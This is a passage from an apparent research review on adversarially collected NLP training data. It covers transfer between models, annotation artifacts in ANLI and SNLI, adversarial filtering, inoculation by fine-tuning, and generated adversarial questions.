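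Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested whether training examples selected by one model also help other models. They had three text classifiers select examples from four datasets, then trained every classifier on every selection. The classifiers were a support vector machine based on word counts and two neural networks, a CNN and an LSTM. Models trained on their own selections beat those trained on random samples of the same size in 60.9% of cases, but models trained on another model's selections did so in only 37.5%. On a set of customer reviews, the support vector machine scored 73.6% when trained on random reviews and 71.1% when trained on reviews the LSTM had selected. Selections transferred better when the task was finding names of people and places in text. There, training on another model's selection nearly always beat training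 on a random sample, though by only a point or two.

The problem is smaller among pretrained transformers. In *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) used data selected with one model to train another, testing BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA in 72 combinations of models, datasets and selection methods. The selected data beat random data in 40 combinations and did worse in 17. When they left out the stage with fewer than 500 extra labels, it did better in 56 and worse in 5. The selection method mattered more than the pair of models. Picking the most uncertain examples failed in 11 of 24 transfers, while a method that also selected for variety failed in 2.

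This fits the pattern in *Beat the AI*, where BERT and RoBERTa learned from questions written against each other, and BiDAF learned little from questions written against any of the models. The comparison with active learning is limited, though, because an active learner picks from existing texts and people only supply the labels. In adversarial collection, the writer decides what to ask and the model only determines which attempts succeed, so the data also reflect what people think is difficult. That may be why questions written against a weak model were still useful to a much stronger one.

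### Facing several adversaries at once

One remedy is to make writers beat a group of models, which Bartolo and colleagues proposed after their retraining experiment but did not try. How much a group helps depends on the rule for winning. In ANLI's later rounds, each attempt was tested against one RoBERTa model drawn at random from a group, so a question needed to fool only that one. Requiring writers to fool every member is stricter. If Bartolo and colleagues had added a second BERT from a separate training run, it would have rejected about 19% of the questions that got past the first, and probably more, because partly correct answers also count as wins for the model.

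A group of RoBERTa models will still share any weaknesses that come from RoBERTa's design and pretraining. For this reason, Dynabench's fourth round of inference data used two models with different designs. But neither ANLI nor Dynabench collected a parallel dataset against a single model, so their results can't show whether using a group produced better training data, and no known experiment has made that comparison.

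In their active learning study, Lowell and colleagues also selected data with committees of ten models of the same type, each trained on a different resampling of the data. The committees chose the texts they disagreed about most, but these selections did not transfer reliably to other types of model. The worst transfer in the study came from a committee of LSTMs. A CNN trained on the customer reviews it selected scored 65.2%, compared with 74.1% when trained on random reviews. A committee of a single type seems to favor the same texts as one model of that type.

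The best positive evidence comes from pooling data collected against different models. Trained on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets, RoBERTa scored 52.7 on the questions that had fooled it, up from 45.9 when trained on SQuAD and only the set collected against RoBERTa. But the pool had three times as many adversarial questions, so its size may account for the gain. Even after pooling, BERT and RoBERTa each scored lower than the other on the questions that had fooled it, so the model used during collection also matters when such questions are used to rank models.

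### Do examples that fool one language model fool or teach another?

For large language models, there is more evidence on whether adversarially written questions fool them than on whether training on such questions improves them. In a 2023 contest, Sung and colleagues gave trivia writers live feedback from search-based question-answering systems and two small language models, DistilBERT and T5. The main search-based system answered 97% of the resulting questions incorrectly. ChatGPT, which was not among the models giving feedback, also missed about two-thirds of those. Some questions were badly written, and the researchers estimated that 39% of all the questions were difficult only for machines and 36% were difficult for people too.

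In *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) had editors and players remove faulty questions, leaving 182 of 399. Skilled people still clearly outperformed ten models, including GPT-4, on the remaining questions. Asked for the president of the country that the second letter of "BRICS" stands for, GPT-4 answered "Russia", naming the country instead of its president. DistilBERT and GPT-4 differ enormously in size and training, so some weaknesses evidently persist across generations of models.

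Other evidence is more limited. *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (2025) had one model write questions aimed at another's weaknesses, and found that questions aimed at a strong model generally transferred to weaker ones. The exception was forecasting questions aimed at OpenAI's o1-mini, which were unusually easy, perhaps because o1-mini forecasts poorly despite its strong benchmark scores. *AdversaBench* (2026) tested transfer from a weak model to a stronger one, which is more useful, with 15 prompts that had defeated an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A preliminary manual review found that "a substantial fraction" also defeated a 70-billion-parameter model, but gave no count. The two models also belong to the same family, where transfer should be easiest.

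No known study since 2022 has trained one large language model on questions that people wrote to fool another. The closest work uses one model to select existing training examples for a second, and its results conflict. *Learn More, Forget Less* (2025) chose examples by their gradients in a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The selected examples improved larger Qwen models as well as ChatGLM3 and Llama 3, which have different designs. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) selected translation examples using an internal feature of a small Gemma model, and this selection did not transfer well to a LLaMA model. How examples are chosen may matter more than how much the models differ, as it did for BERT and its relatives. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) argues that covering the task well matters more than picking difficult examples, which fits the finding that a stronger adversary does not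 by itself produce better training data.

### When ordinary writers can no longer win

A strong adversary also means more work for each successful question. In *Models in the Loop*, 1.86% of the adversarial questions led to confirmed model errors, so writers produced about 54 questions for each success. At roughly a minute per question, each success took nearly an hour.

Some projects have responded by recruiting better writers. In Sung and colleagues' contest, 57% of the questions in sets by trivia experts were acceptable, compared with 38% in sets by college students. The 2024 follow-up relied on experts because crowdworkers had often written ambiguous questions, such as who led the final siege of Constantinople, a city besieged many times. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test with 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, drew mainly on academics and researchers. Their questions had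 to defeat several leading language models at once, and about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts (19%) did so. Expert reviewers then examined those questions. Specialists can evidently still defeat strong models, but on academic subjects that few people ask about. Bartolo and colleagues saw a milder form of this drift away from ordinary questions, and a training set built this way would probably need even more ordinary data alongside it.

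Ordinary crowdworkers may no longer be writing unaided. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, and 44% reported seeing signs in their data that workers had used language models. Most of those researchers had expected it, but half did not know what precautions to take. A bonus for fooling the adversary gives workers another reason to ask a chatbot for help. The resulting questions would then reflect what is hard for one model to answer and easy for another to write, and the human judgement that adversarial collection relies on would enter only at the checking stage.

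Using a deliberately weaker adversary is cheaper. In *Beat the AI*, BiDAF was the easiest model to fool, and the questions collected against it had the fewest unconfirmed answers. RoBERTa learned about as much from those questions as from the ones that fooled RoBERTa itself. Researchers could test whether this still holds by collecting questions against a small current language model and training a much larger one on them.

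## Whether adversarial collection removes annotation artifacts or adds new ones

Researchers turned to adversarial collection partly to remove annotation artifacts, the habits in annotators' writing that reveal the label. If the model has learned these habits, annotators can't fool it by following them. But an annotator who finds another way to fool the model will probably reuse it, and a trick repeated throughout the training set becomes a new artifact. Whether replacing the old artifacts with new ones is worthwhile depends on how large each is, which researchers measure in three main ways.

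### Measuring artifacts

The hypothesis-only test withholds the premises, so any accuracy above the 33.3% expected from guessing must come from the hypothesis. Some of that accuracy comes from ordinary knowledge. One hypothesis in ANLI's second round is that a documentary shows orangutans trying to fly by building their own planes. This is absurd, so a model can guess that it contradicts the premise.

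The second measure looks for words that occur too often with one label. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by how much more common a label is among examples with the word than in the dataset as a whole. That ranking ignores how often the word occurs, so a word seen once would come out on top unless the researchers set an arbitrary cutoff. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, used a standard significance test instead:

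z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ (1/3 for SNLI) is the share expected if the word were unrelated to the label.

Suppose "not" occurs in 300 hypotheses, of which 180 are contradictions, 60 are neutral and 60 are entailed. Then p̂ is 0.6 and z is 0.267 / 0.027, or 9.8. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever a hypothesis contains "not" is right on 60% of these examples without using the premise. If "not" occurred only 15 times, 9 of them in contradictions, z would be 2.2. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so some will be this skewed by chance, and the strict threshold that Gardner and colleagues set is about 5. A common word that occurs 30,000 times and carries one label in 36% of cases also has a z of 9.8, although a ranking by proportion would put it near the bottom.

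Gardner and colleagues found many such words in SNLI. The words most strongly tied to the neutral label were "for" and "to", which fits annotators' habit of writing neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose. To see whether models pick up on such words, they fed single words to an ALBERT model trained on SNLI. For each label, the 50 words most strongly tied to it raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the 50 words least tied to it. They concede that one-word inputs are unnatural.

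Word overlap is the third measure. In a sample of MNLI, entailed hypotheses contained an average of 4.5 words absent from their premises, compared with 5.8 for contradictory hypotheses and 7.2 for neutral ones. A model can therefore favor "neutral" when a hypothesis contains many new words.

### What remains in Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues ran the hypothesis-only test with RoBERTa on ANLI. The table gives its accuracy after training on hypotheses from different sources.

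| Hypotheses used for training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 | 71.8 | 62.0 |
| ANLI | 51.0 | 42.6 | 41.5 | 47.0 | 51.9 |
| All of these and FEVER | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 71.4 | 60.2 |

Cues in SNLI and MNLI hypotheses don't help a model on ANLI's tests, but ANLI's hypotheses contain cues of their own. A model trained on ANLI's hypotheses without the premises scored 8 to 18 points above chance on ANLI, compared with 38 points on SNLI and 29 on MNLI for a model trained the same way on those datasets. Nie and colleagues call the ANLI scores "slightly above chance", which is fair for round 3 but not for round 1. Adding the premises raised the ANLI-trained model's scores on rounds 2 and 3 by less than two points.

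The cues transfer from ANLI to MNLI but not the other way. A model trained only on ANLI's hypotheses scored 51.9% on MNLI, so ANLI's training data must contain many of the ordinary patterns. This is probably because the training set includes examples that the adversary answered correctly, in which the old cues still predict the right label, while the test sets contain only the adversary's errors. In the twenty-round study, an adversary likewise lowered hypothesis-only accuracy but left it near 70%.

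Williams, a linguist who had worked on ANLI, examined the content of its examples with Thrush and Kiela in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020). One expert spent several hundred hours tagging all 3,200 development examples with the kinds of reasoning needed to reach the label. An example can have several tags.

| Reasoning needed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
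| Numbers, dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic (negation, synonyms, comparisons, "and" and "or") | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Reference (who or what a word refers to) | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Tricky (wordplay, implied meaning, reordered syntax) | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Outside knowledge and plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

Williams and colleagues expected writers to converge on whatever each adversary found difficult. If the first adversary was bad at numbers, round 1 would fill up with numbers. The next adversary would learn from those examples, and writers would have to try something else. Numerical examples did become less common, but nearly all of the fall came in round 3, when the project added news, fiction and how-to guides to the Wikipedia passages. Only 3.5% of the fiction examples needed numbers, compared with 39.7% of the Wikipedia examples across all rounds.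 About 873 of the 2,200 Wikipedia examples needed numbers, and 793 of those came from rounds 1 and 2. That leaves about 80 of the 200 Wikipedia examples in round 3, or 40%, so on Wikipedia passages writers relied on numbers about as much in the last round as in the first.

The share of examples that need basic reasoning is better evidence of a shift. It rose by ten points between rounds 1 and 2, when the passages came from the same source, though the adversary changed from BERT to RoBERTa. By the same subtraction, it stayed at about 42% on the Wikipedia passages of round 3, so the further rise also came from the new genres. Within basic reasoning, negation and word relations such as synonyms rose most. The word "not" appeared 46 times in the 1,000 hypotheses of round 1, 75 times in the 1,000 of round 2 and 131 times in the 1,200 of round 3, while "born" fell from 65 to 51 to 16. Between the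 first and last rounds, examples whose plausibility is a matter of opinion tripled, and those about parts and wholes, or places within places, halved.

The type of reasoning an example requires can also reveal its label. In round 1, only 17% of the numerical examples were neutral, against 54% of those that needed outside knowledge. A model that recognises that an example is about dates or ages can often rule out "neutral". This link is probably weaker in practice, because the expert tagged only the reasoning that decided the label, and a hypothesis can mention a year for other reasons.

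A second expert tagged 200 of the examples. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.68 for numbers, 0.45 for basic reasoning and 0.16 for outside knowledge. The results for numbers are therefore much more reliable than the slow rise found in examples that need outside knowledge.

### How a trick becomes a pattern

*Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* describes adversarial collection from the question writers' perspective. Three annotators with postgraduate training in linguistics and language processing wrote 100 questions for a 2022 workshop, working against a strong, fixed question-answering model. They noticed that the model tended to give short answers and "decided to turn it into an adversarial-attack strategy" by asking for full ones. When they asked for the "full location" of a TV show's plot, the model answered "South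 Pacific Ocean" and left out the mysterious island. A model trained on many such questions could learn to mark a longer stretch of text whenever a question contains "full", without learning anything about what people want to know.

The annotators listed other tricks that worked, such as asking as a five-year-old would or asking about something that appears several times in the passage. Questions about names and dates rarely worked, which matches the shift away from "when" questions in Kaushik and colleagues' study. Practice seems to have helped. In sessions with a single annotator, the share of questions that fooled the model rose from zero to 44%, then 50%, then 61%, though these sessions produced only 43 clear results. But each success still took about 26 minutes, which gives people writing questions good reason to reuse tricks. The annotators recommend keeping a list of strategies and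 suggest that the collection website store them with their success rates. This would save time but probably make the data more repetitive.

They acknowledged that many of their successful questions were unnatural, and they expected datasets of this kind to drift towards long and strange examples. One of their questions begins "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass" and continues for another 17 words. They proposed that collection websites score questions for naturalness. They also thought adversarial collection might be more valuable for systems that write their own answers, because requiring each answer to be one unbroken stretch of text had forced them to word questions awkwardly.

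Gardner and colleagues' mathematics helps explain how such habits become artifacts. Take a task with two equally common labels. A writer thinks of an example containing a certain word, and if it has the second label, discards it with probability r and thinks of another. For every 100 examples with the first label that survive, 100(1 − r) with the second label survive, so the share with the first label is

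p = 1 / (2 − r)

With no discarding, this probability is 50%. With r at 10% it is 52.6%, which looks harmless, but its z-statistic passes 5 once the word has occurred about 9,000 times. Collecting more data the same way makes the bias easier to detect and, for a large model, easier to learn, so larger datasets are more likely to have artifacts.

Adversarial collection adds another round of filtering, which can reverse an existing artifact. Suppose a model associates "not" with contradiction, so that it correctly labels 90% of the contradictions containing "not" but only 40% of the entailed examples containing it. If writers submit 100 of each and the project keeps only the model's errors, 10 contradictions and 60 entailed examples remain. Now 86% of the examples containing "not" are entailed, so the word predicts entailment instead of contradiction. Keeping the examples that failed to fool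 the model, as ANLI's training set does, weakens this effect. The effect may be one reason why, in Kaushik and colleagues' study, randomly chosen adversarial questions made better training data for most tests than the questions that fooled the model.

Recruiting more writers reduces annotation artifacts when the writers' habits differ, because the habits average out. Gardner and colleagues point out that it does not help with habits that all the writers share, for example because they read the same instructions. Writers facing the same adversary also share habits, because they all target its weak points.

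### Filtering the training data

Adversarial filtering doesn't add artifacts from annotators' new writing habits, because it only removes existing examples. AFLite searches for the subset of a dataset on which simple classifiers do worst. Checking every subset would take too long, so the algorithm repeatedly scores the remaining examples for predictability and deletes a batch of the most predictable ones above a threshold.

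*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), a study of how models judge the order of events, filtered its examples using 20 classifiers and a threshold of 0.8. If 15 classifiers predicted an example's label and 13 were right, the example scored 13/15, or 0.87, and the filter removed it.

Repeating the filtering matters because deleting one group of examples changes which patterns remain. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI in a single pass with a single model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the result, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure had cut the data to the same size. Filtering also removed many of the clues to the label in the hypotheses. RoBERTa's hypothesis-only accuracy fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, though that is still 15 points above chance. The method also uses up data. *WinoGrande* used 6,000 of its 53,000 examples to fine-tune the RoBERTa that computes embeddings for the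 classifiers, then discarded them.

To test whether filtered data train better models, Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa separately on the full SNLI, on the 182,000 examples that remained after a milder filter, and on a random sample of the same size. They then tested each model on data from other sources without further training. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

| Test | Full SNLI | Random sample | Filtered |
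|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, same words in another order | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| HANS, hypothesis is a run of words from the premise | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| HANS, hypothesis is a clause or phrase of the premise | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |
| World knowledge | 51.8 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| Antonyms and numbers | 77.9 | 68.4 | 79.1 |
| Spelling errors | 79.8 | 78.6 | 79.5 |

The filtered set, a third the size of SNLI, produced gains of 6 to 18 points on HANS and differences of about 2 points or less on the other rows. The HANS gains are large, but Le Bras and colleagues used only the cases where the right answer is "not entailed", so a model that had just become more reluctant to answer "entailment" would also improve. Scores in the third row also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points for the filtered set. The advantage was smaller after further training on ANLI. A RoBERTa trained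 first on filtered SNLI scored 65.1% on round 1, against 58.5% for one trained first on all of SNLI, and was ahead by 0.8 and 2.7 points on the other two rounds.

The method worked less well on images. Le Bras and colleagues filtered ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, down to 40% of its size and tested on photographs chosen because models misclassify them. Their best model scored 10.4% after training on the filtered set and 8.5% after training on a random set of the same size, which they report as an improvement in generalization. The same model scored 20.6% after training on all of ImageNet, so filtering the full dataset roughly halved the score.

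Gardner and colleagues tried a related method, which keeps the SNLI examples that a model finds ambiguous during training. The kept examples had far fewer suspicious words, both common and rare, than a random sample of the same size. But the researchers find it unsatisfying to discard a whole example because of one word. "Nobody" almost always signals contradiction in SNLI, so a strict filter could remove nearly every example that contains it, and a model would then learn nothing about the word.

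### SWAG and HellaSwag

In SWAG, released in August 2018, a system must choose the most plausible of four continuations of a short scene. People wrote the correct endings, and a language model generated the wrong ones. Wrong endings that a classifier detected easily were repeatedly replaced with ones it could not easily detect. The best system at release scored about 59%, and people scored 88%. Within two months, BERT reached 86%.

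HellaSwag, the 2019 successor to SWAG, used a better text generator and BERT itself as the filter. BERT scored below 50% on it, while people scored above 95%. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3%.

Le Bras and colleagues point out that, with this design, a model can learn to tell machine-written text from human text. If all the wrong endings are machine-written, any trace of the machine's style marks them as wrong, so the method has created a new artifact. The filter removes only the traces that its classifier can detect, and a stronger model may find the rest. AFLite avoids this problem because it deletes existing examples instead of generating new ones. GPT-4's score is harder to interpret, because by 2023 language models might well have been able to do the task properly, and we can't tell from the score alone whether GPT-4 did so or relied on artifacts.

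### Whether fewer artifacts bring better transfer

Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, tested directly whether cleaner data make better training data. Professional annotators wrote 8,500 inference examples under each of five sets of instructions. In the baseline, which followed MNLI, annotators read a premise and wrote one sentence for each of three labels. One variant used a whole paragraph as the premise. In two others, annotators edited existing text, either the premise itself or a similar sentence, instead of writing from scratch. In the last, annotators wrote sentences that were true or false of one premise but not of a second, similar one.

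All four variants weakened the associations between words and labels. Editing the premise largely removed the association between negation and contradiction, and no strong new one replaced it. This is probably because the three hypotheses start from the same sentence, so any word kept during editing appears under all three labels. Some overlap cues remained, with 2.5 new words in the average entailed hypothesis and 4.3 in the average neutral one.

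Bowman and colleagues then tested transfer more broadly than most of the adversarial studies did. They trained RoBERTa and XLNet, a similar transformer, on each dataset before training them on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight different language tasks. Every new dataset gave better results than skipping the inference data, but the baseline reliably helped most. ANLI did no better than the baseline. The annotators wrote the baseline first, so they had received more feedback by the time they wrote the four variants. That should have favoured the variants, which makes the baseline's better results more convincing.

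The twenty-round study also found that, on out-of-domain inference tests, training on data with fewer cues did no better than training on standard data. The gains from AFLite are the main evidence that removing cues helps, and they are largest on HANS, which targets one specific shortcut. Removing a cue seems to help on tests where relying on it gives wrong answers, but there is little evidence that it helps much elsewhere. These experiments all used models from 2021 or earlier.

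The disagreement is partly about which patterns a model should ignore. Gardner and colleagues argue that in any task that requires understanding language, no single word should predict the label, and they call such tasks competency problems. "Amazing" is usually a good sign in a film review, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic. On this view, a model that relies on the word has learned how people write reviews without necessarily learning to understand them. Gardner and colleagues accept that the pattern is useful to someone who only wants to classify reviews.

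They also worked out that, under strong simplifying assumptions, editing examples removes such patterns when the edits change the label about half the time, whichever word they change. In a set of yes-or-no questions where edits to a typical word changed the label about 43% of the time, nearly all the suspicious patterns disappeared. In a set of film reviews where every edit reversed the label, the patterns were as strong as before. An adversarial project that asks writers to edit examples until the model fails could check its data in the same way.

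*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that balancing a dataset is bound to fail, because too little balancing leaves misleading patterns in place and too much removes information that a model should use. For example, the word "amazing" suggests that a review is positive. A model trained on data in which the word is neutral has to learn that association from somewhere else, and it may do worse on the reviews that people write.

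## Mixing adversarial with standard data, and writing adversarial data by machine

Models trained only on adversarial questions usually did worse on ordinary ones, both in the randomised study by Kaushik and colleagues and in *Beat the AI*, and adding standard data recovered most of the loss. The loss may occur because models learn something from adversarial examples that conflicts with ordinary questions, in which case some of it should remain after mixing. Or it may occur because a small, purely adversarial set leaves out too much of what people usually ask, in which case a modest amount of standard data should remove it.

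In an appendix to *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo and colleagues tested mixing directly by adding 2,000 SQuAD questions to each of the training sets their writers had produced with and without an adversary. The table gives the F1 of the ELECTRA models trained on each mixture.

| Training data | SQuAD | Questions that fooled BERT | Questions that fooled RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 standard questions | 85.7 | 28.3 | 21.1 |
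| 2,000 adversarial questions | 85.0 | 34.2 | 26.9 |
| 2,000 standard, plus SQuAD questions | 88.9 | 28.6 | 22.7 |
| 2,000 adversarial, plus SQuAD questions | 89.3 | 34.1 | 27.3 |

The small loss on SQuAD became a small gain, and the model trained on adversarial questions still scored about 5 points higher on the adversarial tests. Differences of less than a point on SQuAD are weak evidence, but the result favours the second explanation.

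### Inoculation

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, studied much smaller doses. They worked with challenge sets, which researchers make by altering existing examples in ways that defeat models but not people. A model may fail on such a set because its training data never covered the case, or because it can't learn the case at all. To tell these apart, they took a trained model, continued its training on a few challenge examples, and tested it again on both the challenge set and the original test. They distinguished three outcomes:

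- The model does well on the challenge set and keeps its score on the original test. The training data had a gap, and a few examples were enough to fill it.
- Neither score moves. The model cannot adapt, so the weakness lies in the model.
- The score on the original test falls, whatever happens on the challenge set. The two datasets conflict in some way, for example because one contains artifacts that the other lacks.

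They tried this on five inference sets and one question-answering set, using networks that predate BERT. All three outcomes occurred.

| Challenge set | How its makers altered the examples | Effect of a small dose |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Added "and true is true" to the hypothesis | Gap nearly closed, original score held |
| Negation | Added "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | Gap nearly closed, original score held |
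| Spelling errors | Misspelled words | Little change on either test |
| Length mismatch | Added "and true is true" five times to the premise | Little change on either test |
| Numerical reasoning | Wrote pairs that contain quantities | Gap closed, original score fell |
| Adversarial SQuAD | Added a misleading sentence to the end of the passage | About 60% of the gap closed, original score fell |

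On the first two sets, one of the models closed more than 90% of the gap with only 100 examples, which is less than 0.03% of MNLI's training data. If researchers already know which shortcut a model uses, they may not need a large adversarial dataset to remove it. Adversarial collection is more useful for finding weaknesses that nobody has identified yet.

The numerical set shows how adding a small amount of adversarial data can do harm. A model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 sentence pairs, and Liu, Schwartz and Smith found that it could do well on the set without arithmetic. In 35% of the examples, the hypothesis contains "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. Three simple rules of this kind label over 80% of the set correctly. A model that learns them will misjudge ordinary sentences containing the same phrases. Similarly, a model can do well on Adversarial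 SQuAD by ignoring the last sentence of every passage, but it then gets questions wrong when that sentence holds the answer. In both cases, performance probably drops because of a narrow pattern in the added data rather than the difficulty of the examples.

Unlike mixing, this method uses only challenge examples in the extra training, so some of the loss may come from forgetting the original data. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), a study of reasoning about tables, later found the same trade-off with RoBERTa. Inoculating models with 100 to 300 altered examples raised scores on the altered tests and lowered them on the original ones. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) treats challenge examples as a way to improve question-answering models, not just to diagnose them, and raises the same concern about overfitting to the challenge set's artifacts.

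### Questions written by a machine

People write adversarial questions slowly, so Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues trained a model to imitate them. They describe the method in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021). It has four steps:

1. Take a passage from Wikipedia.
2. Use a RoBERTa model to pick out the spans of text that could serve as answers.
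3. Give each passage and answer to BART, a text-generating model, which writes a question. They had fine-tuned BART on 10,000 SQuAD questions and the 30,000 adversarial training questions from *Beat the AI*.
4. Have six question-answering models answer each question. If at least five give the intended answer, keep the question. If fewer do, but at least two agree with one another, replace the answer with theirs. Otherwise discard the question.

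For a passage about the actors who played the Master in *Doctor Who*, a generator trained only on SQuAD produced a question about who portrayed the character in a named episode. One trained on the adversarial questions produced a harder question, about whether Derek Jacobi or John Simm had played him first. Training on adversarial data alone also led to more invalid questions. In samples of 30, the share of valid questions was 90% for the SQuAD generator, 77% for the generator trained on all the adversarial data, and 93% for one trained on both.

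An early experiment trained separate generators on equal amounts of standard and adversarial data, and each wrote about 87,600 questions for training RoBERTa. Compared with training on imitations of SQuAD, training on imitations of the questions that had fooled BiDAF raised F1 by 4 to 12 points on the adversarial tests and lowered it by 2 on SQuAD. The trade-off found with human-written questions therefore also appears with machine-written ones. The machine-written questions were also a poor substitute for human ones. On the questions that had fooled BERT, RoBERTa scored 65.3 after training on the human questions and 44.1 after training only on the best generator's questions.

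The researchers therefore trained first on the machine-written questions and then on the human ones. Each row of the table adds data to the row above. The last column comes from a randomised trial in which new writers tried to fool each model. It gives the share of questions that fooled the model and passed an expert's check, averaged over writers so that the most productive ones don't dominate.

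| Training data | Fooled BiDAF (F1) | Fooled BERT (F1) | Fooled RoBERTa (F1) | Fooling rate, new writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.2 | 43.3 | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| Plus 30,000 human adversarial questions | 73.9 | 64.8 | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| Plus 314,811 machine-written questions | 76.0 | 68.3 | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| Plus 1.5 million more, on other passages | 76.2 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 12.3% |

The human adversarial questions gave most of the gain on the fixed tests, but barely made the model harder for new writers to fool. The machine-written questions halved the rate at which writers fooled it. This is good evidence of robustness against people who adapt to the model, at least on the SQuAD passages used in the trial. The last 1.5 million questions added almost nothing on the fixed tests, and writers fooled the model trained on them more often.

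The MRQA test sets, on which Kaushik and colleagues had found lower performance, are more directly relevant to the dispute. The table gives F1 for six of the twelve sets.

| Test | SQuAD only | Plus human adversarial | Plus 314,811 machine-written | Plus 1.5 million more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 90.4 | 90.2 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| NewsQA | 57.5 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 63.1 |
| TriviaQA | 69.0 | 70.8 | 70.2 | 65.5 |
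| SearchQA | 20.8 | 25.5 | 29.5 | 34.3 |
| HotpotQA | 68.9 | 72.0 | 75.3 | 75.5 |
| Natural Questions | 58.5 | 68.7 | 68.7 | 68.8 |
| Average | 60.9 | 64.2 | 66.3 | 66.9 |

Adding human adversarial questions to a full standard dataset raised scores on five of the six tests, including by 10 points on real search queries, and left the SQuAD score almost unchanged. Adversarial questions therefore don't damage performance elsewhere when a model also trains on plenty of standard ones. But the experiment doesn't show that adversarial questions are better to add than standard ones, because the researchers didn't add 30,000 more standard questions for comparison. In the randomised study, standard questions added to existing data helped on MRQA about as much as adversarial ones.

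Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues report that the machine-written questions improved results on nine of the twelve tests and did not significantly lower them on the other three. That understates the loss on TriviaQA, where the score fell by more than 5 points with the largest set. On the six tests missing from the table, the average rose from 59.7 with SQuAD alone to 65.1 with everything added. Most of that gain came from DROP, whose questions were written to defeat BiDAF, and where the score rose by 20 points.

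### Helping the writers

A generator can also assist people instead of replacing them. *Models in the Loop* mainly studies this approach. Bartolo and colleagues let writers request a suggested question and then accept, edit or ignore it. They varied the data used to train the generator, the way the system chose which suggestion to show, and whether it also proposed an answer. For example, the system could show the questions that the generator rated most likely or those that the adversary answered worst. The table compares three assisted set-ups with the two unassisted ones, with 2,000 training questions from each. In the last two rows, the generator had learned from adversarial questions and also proposed answers.

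| Set-up | Median time per question | Fooling rate | Fooled BERT (F1) | Fooled RoBERTa (F1) | MRQA average (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no help | 57.2 s | 0.63% | 28.3 | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| Standard, likeliest suggestions | 37.5 s | 0.62% | 25.3 | 20.3 | 53.6 |
| Adversarial, no help | 61.5 s | 1.86% | 34.2 | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Adversarial, likeliest suggestions | 38.5 s | 5.63% | 40.3 | 30.7 | 55.9 |
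| Adversarial, hardest suggestions | 44.2 s | 9.46% | 36.2 | 30.3 | 55.2 |

Help from the generator cut writing time by more than a third and raised the fooling rate fivefold in the best case. Each confirmed model-fooling question took about a seventh of the time unassisted writers needed. Writers requested less than one suggestion per question on average, though they could have requested more.

Data from the best assisted set-ups raised F1 above that of unassisted adversarial data by up to 6 points on the questions that had fooled BERT, nearly 4 on those that had fooled RoBERTa and 1.5 on SQuAD. On MRQA, all fifteen assisted set-ups with an adversary beat unassisted standard writing, but none matched unassisted adversarial writing. When the researchers added 2,000 SQuAD questions to every set, two of the fifteen slightly beat unassisted adversarial writing, with a best score of 61.0 against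 60.1. The fooling rate was a poor guide to how useful the data were, since the three adversarial set-ups with the lowest fooling rates, out of sixteen, gave the three best MRQA averages. Suggestions probably lead many writers to ask the same kinds of question, which would help on tests that resemble the generator's training data and hurt on others, but the researchers did not test this.

### Imitating hard examples

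In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) wanted hard inference examples without having anyone compete against a model. They trained RoBERTa on MNLI and picked out the most ambiguous quarter of the examples, those where the model's confidence in the right label varied most during training. They gave GPT-3 each of these examples along with four similar ones, and it wrote new examples in the same pattern. One MNLI example restated a 5% chance that a part has no defects as a 95% chance that it has one, and GPT-3's imitation restated 1% of seats being vacant as 99% being occupied.

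They then kept the half of GPT-3's output on which the RoBERTa model wavered most. The measure is

σ(x) = maximum over labels y of the standard deviation of pₑ(y|x) over e

where pₑ(y|x) is the probability that the model gave label y after the e-th pass through its training data. If the probability of entailment was 10%, 90%, 50%, 90% and 10% after five passes, its standard deviation is 0.36. If it stayed at 90%, the standard deviation is 0 and the example is too easy to be useful.

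Finally, two workers labelled each example and could make small corrections. They changed only 3.5% of the final 107,885 examples. In pilots, workers who rewrote freely had reintroduced the familiar artifacts, so the researchers asked for as few changes as possible.

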